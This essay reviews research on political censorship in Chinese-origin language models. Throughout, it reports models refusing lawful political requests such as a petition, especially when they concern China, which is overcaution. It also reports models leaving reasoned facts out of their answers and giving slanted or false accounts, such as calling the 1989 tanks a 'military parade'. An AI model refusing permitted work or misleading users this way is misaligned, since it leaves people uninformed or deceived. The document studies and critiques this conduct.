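The most direct test for a filter is to put the same question to the developer's own service and to the same model running elsewhere. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested 20 models on questions about company annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on Moonshot's API but answered all 20 when he accessed it another way. The refusals almost certainly came from Moonshot's service rather than the model's weights. Political leaders' names seem to have triggered them, although the questions were about matters such as revenue and cash flow.

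For DeepSeek-R1, however, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites earlier research that found the model's political censorship persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its answers. So a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't be the only cause.

This kind of comparison can mislead if the two routes use different versions of the model or different system prompts. The second host may also have its own filter.

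Some filters are recognisable without access to the model's weights. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max for the date of Taiwan's National Day, it returned an error code, which a language model doesn't produce itself. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites journalists who watched 01.AI's Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

### R1's reasoning and its final answers

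Researchers can also compare R1's visible reasoning with its final answer. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each.

Twelve topics produced an error or an empty reply. For the rest, the team counted how many of each topic's words appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer. For 72 topics, or 11% of the total, at least one of these words appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with technology or the environment.

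The result suggests that R1 often had relevant material and left it out, so gaps in the pre-training text can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show whether training or a filter removed the material. The measure is also crude, because an answer that discusses a topic in other words scores zero.

The control group had only 20 topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. None scored zero, but if the true rate were 11% for these topics too, a group of 20 would contain no zeros about 9% of the time. The controls were also all unrelated to China, so the study can't separate the effect of a topic being censored from the effect of it being about China.

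Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 model and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency" and "objective", and contained "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's replies did. The team sees traces of propaganda in "innovation" and "enhance" because both words are common in the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, since both words are also common in business reports and V3 has its own style.

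### Taiwan in two languages and two scripts

In February 2026, Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and did not evade the question or use phrases such as "One China principle". The table shows the number of passes for nine of the models.

| Model | Chinese | English |
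|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

These scores measure both accuracy and agreement with one side of a dispute. "Who is the President of Taiwan?" has a factual answer, but no answer to "Which country does Taiwan belong to?" would satisfy both governments. A model that said only that Taiwan's status was disputed could fail. Ko scored the answers himself, with a second reader for doubtful cases, and used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models under test, as a research assistant.

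He reports that 15 of the 17 models answered differently in the two languages. His results support only 12, because five models got the same verdict on every question in both languages. Two of the five passed everything and two failed everything.

Ko suggests that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi did worse in English because their developers aim propaganda at foreigners. He calls this speculative, and the numbers are too small to support it. Kimi K2.5 and the older of his two Qwen models each did worse in English by a single question. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko's test gives a p-value of 0.046, but it relies on an approximation that works poorly for so few cases. By chance alone, all four differences would favour the same language one time in eight.

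Ko's Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan, rather than the Simplified characters used on the mainland. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites an earlier Taiwan benchmark in which Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. So the Chinese models may have seemed more open in Chinese because of the script.

Switching a prompt between Simplified and Traditional characters is a cleaner test than translating it, since the meaning stays the same. But a filter with a keyword list in Simplified characters could produce a difference in the answers as easily as training could. Repeating the test on downloaded weights would help to show which is the cause.

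### Refusals and false answers

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in February 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Pan and Xu also found that DeepSeek missed the key facts completely 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models and about 8% for BaiChuan, so the model that refused most was not the least accurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

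They tried to rule out other explanations in two ways. First, they asked the questions in English. All the models refused less often, but the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin, which suggests that Chinese-language text is not the main cause of the refusals.

They also looked at 30 less sensitive topics and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. This makes a general technical weakness unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against gaps in the pre-training text. They had checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on these topics, so Chinese websites presumably cover them better than banned topics. Missing text could therefore produce the same pattern, but it should lead a model to guess, as with the "Japanese scientist", more often than to refuse. Frequent refusals are better evidence of later training or a filter.

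The study's version of ChatGLM predates the Interim Measures and refused far less than the three later Chinese models. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, but ChatGLM is a single model from a different developer, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins may explain why it refused less.

### From refusal to reframing

When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that give no such warning. They collected 21,708 answers from nine small open-weight models (seven of them Chinese) that can read images. Some prompts included a photograph, while others only named a person or event.

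Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, decided whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the Chinese government's account. In one answer that promoted this account, a model called the column of tanks in Beijing in 1989 a "military parade". The main results use Claude's judgements. The study includes four successive Qwen models.

| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
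|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The national standard's tests reward roughly this behaviour. But the 5% limit on refusals was already public in July 2024, a month before Alibaba released the first of these models, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the later models changed so much. Alibaba may, however, have needed time to adapt.

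Better image recognition could partly explain the trend. A model that doesn't recognise the tanks can't reframe the event, and newer models probably recognise more. Across all nine models, 36.5% of answers gave the official account when the prompt named the subject in words, but only 9.8% did when it showed a picture of the same subject. Separate text-only results for each Qwen version would show whether the trend holds without the images.

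The typical answer also became about four times as long, so a judge had more text in which to find a slanted phrase. The models differ in size and design, and with only four of them, an unbroken rise or fall would occur by chance one time in twelve.

The effect of language is better established. Across all the models, 16% of answers in Chinese promoted the official account, compared with 6% in English. The two foreign models also promoted it more often in Chinese (6.4%) than in English (1.6%), although Chinese rules did not govern their training. Pre-training text is the most likely cause. State media are common enough online to influence models, at least in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that they supply up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

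The difference between Chinese and foreign models is less certain. In Claude's judgements, the Chinese models are 3.2 times as likely as the foreign ones to promote the official account, but the ratio is only 1.6 in the judgements of GPT-5.5 and of three human experts. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experts often disagreed about what counted as official framing. Both model judges missed more than half of the cases the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

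Yang and colleagues argue that governance explains the difference between Chinese and foreign models better than generic causes do, because the difference is concentrated on sensitive images. On those images, the rate was 18.4% for Chinese models and 5.9% for foreign ones, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. On harmless images, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%, a gap of 3.2 points. But the ratio between the rates is larger on harmless images, where the foreign models produced only two such answers. The comparison is weak evidence because the rates on harmless images are so close to zero.

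### One petition, different cities

The strongest experiment changes one detail in a request and keeps the model the same. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues ran this experiment in September on recent models, including Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek model. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. In an invented example, a request for a petition against barking dogs would name Beijing and Shanghai in one version, Washington and Atlanta in another, and two fictional towns in a third. Only the city names and the word for the government would differ.

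| Share refused, in English | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between otherwise identical requests. The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, organising raised the refusal rate from 24% to 54%.

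This fits the concern with social mobilisation in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. But researchers described the same priority in Chinese social media censorship in 2013, ten years before the Measures, so developers could have picked it up from older internet rules and habits.

The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify such requests, three of the four recognised them as this harmless kind of criticism 95% of the time. Excessive caution by developers is therefore a more plausible explanation for the refusals than models misunderstanding the requests.

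When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries fell to about 20 points, partly because the models deflected more often, for example by sending the user to official channels. They deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

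The experiment shows that the place a request concerns affects how often models refuse it, but it doesn't show why. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a service's filter as refusals, so they can't separate the effect of filters from that of training. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though they didn't need a Chinese regulator's approval.

The result of a simpler comparison in the same study depended on which models were included. On 116 harmful requests, half of them political, the Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse, compared with the American models, was 18 points larger for politics than for other subjects. Assigning the "Chinese" and "American" labels at random produced a difference at least this large about 24% of the time, and the difference disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

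Zhipu's models are the least examined. Yang and colleagues included the small GLM-4.6V-Flash, and Spörer tested GLM-5 only on finance.

### How far regulation explains the answers

Regulation is probably a major cause of refusals in Chinese services offered to the public. The refusals are too specific to Chinese politics to be a technical accident, and providers face penalties for prohibited answers. But none of these studies separates the effect of the Interim Measures from that of the older censorship rules that Chinese internet companies already followed.

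One-sided answers are weaker evidence that a developer was trying to comply with Chinese rules, because censorship has influenced the Chinese text available online for decades and a model can pick up a slant from that text. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) varied language and subject together and found that DeepSeek differed most from Western models on scenarios about institutions in Mandarin. The paper interprets this as content moderation. But censorship has also altered Chinese text about institutions, so pre-training could have the same effect.

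In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. They found that Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed from those aimed at domestic users. The same Chinese law applies to the developers of both, so the difference probably has something to do with their customers.

A better test would follow one developer's model through each stage. Researchers could compare the pre-trained model with the finished chatbot to see what later training changed, then compare the downloaded chatbot with the hosted service to find the filter's effect. To attribute a change to a particular rule, they would also need versions from before and after it, or one version for China and another for export. The proposed export controls might lead some companies to make such pairs.

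### Legal compliance and factual accuracy

An answer can satisfy Chinese law and still be misleading, and an accurate answer can break the law. Qwen3 scored 98% in the Tongji compliance test, while Qwen3 Max scored zero on Ko's questions, but neither score measures accuracy. The two results are compatible because calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China is acceptable in the first test and fails the second.

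A refusal leaves the user uninformed but states nothing false. The answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is wrong by any country's standards, and arguably also breaks the Interim Measures.

Defenders of Chinese developers can fairly say that all developers build local laws and values into their models. Buyl and colleagues found differences over progressive values even among American models. Ball and Hackemann describe how the Trump administration pressed for the removal of instructions about diversity, and how Elon Musk ordered changes to the chatbot Grok because he disagreed with its answers. Societies also disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

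Treating American answers as the neutral standard would be unfair. Local values can justify different judgements about what a model should discuss, but they can't justify false statements, such as calling a detention centre a training school. It also matters whether users can choose another model, which is harder in China because the authorities block foreign services.

### Is alignment research a censor's toolkit?

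Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship. The same method can train a model to withhold bomb instructions or information about a historical event. A developer can also filter the pre-training text, choose annotators who share its politics, or block answers once the service is running. Better classifiers and more reliable training make each of these methods more effective, whoever uses them.

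They don't object to all restrictions. They define misuse as alignment that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

The strongest reply is that censors don't need this research. A government can ban a model, and a company can block words with a simple list. Abandoning alignment would remove everyone's protection against dangerous advice, and censorship would continue with cruder tools. Ball and Hackemann accept much of this and oppose stopping the research.

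I find the reply persuasive for refusals but less so for reframing, because a word list can't produce a fluent but misleading account of a massacre.

 

Reframing can also come from pre-training on censored text, without any alignment. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much of the reframing developers add in later training, which the audits can't yet show.

Ball and Hackemann want developers to open their alignment policies and data to independent auditors, and they want tests of political bias that cover more countries. DeepSeek's unpublished guidelines for labelling R1's safety data would be a good place to start. They would show whether the company told its labellers to treat political answers as unsafe, which auditors cannot establish by questioning the finished chatbot.
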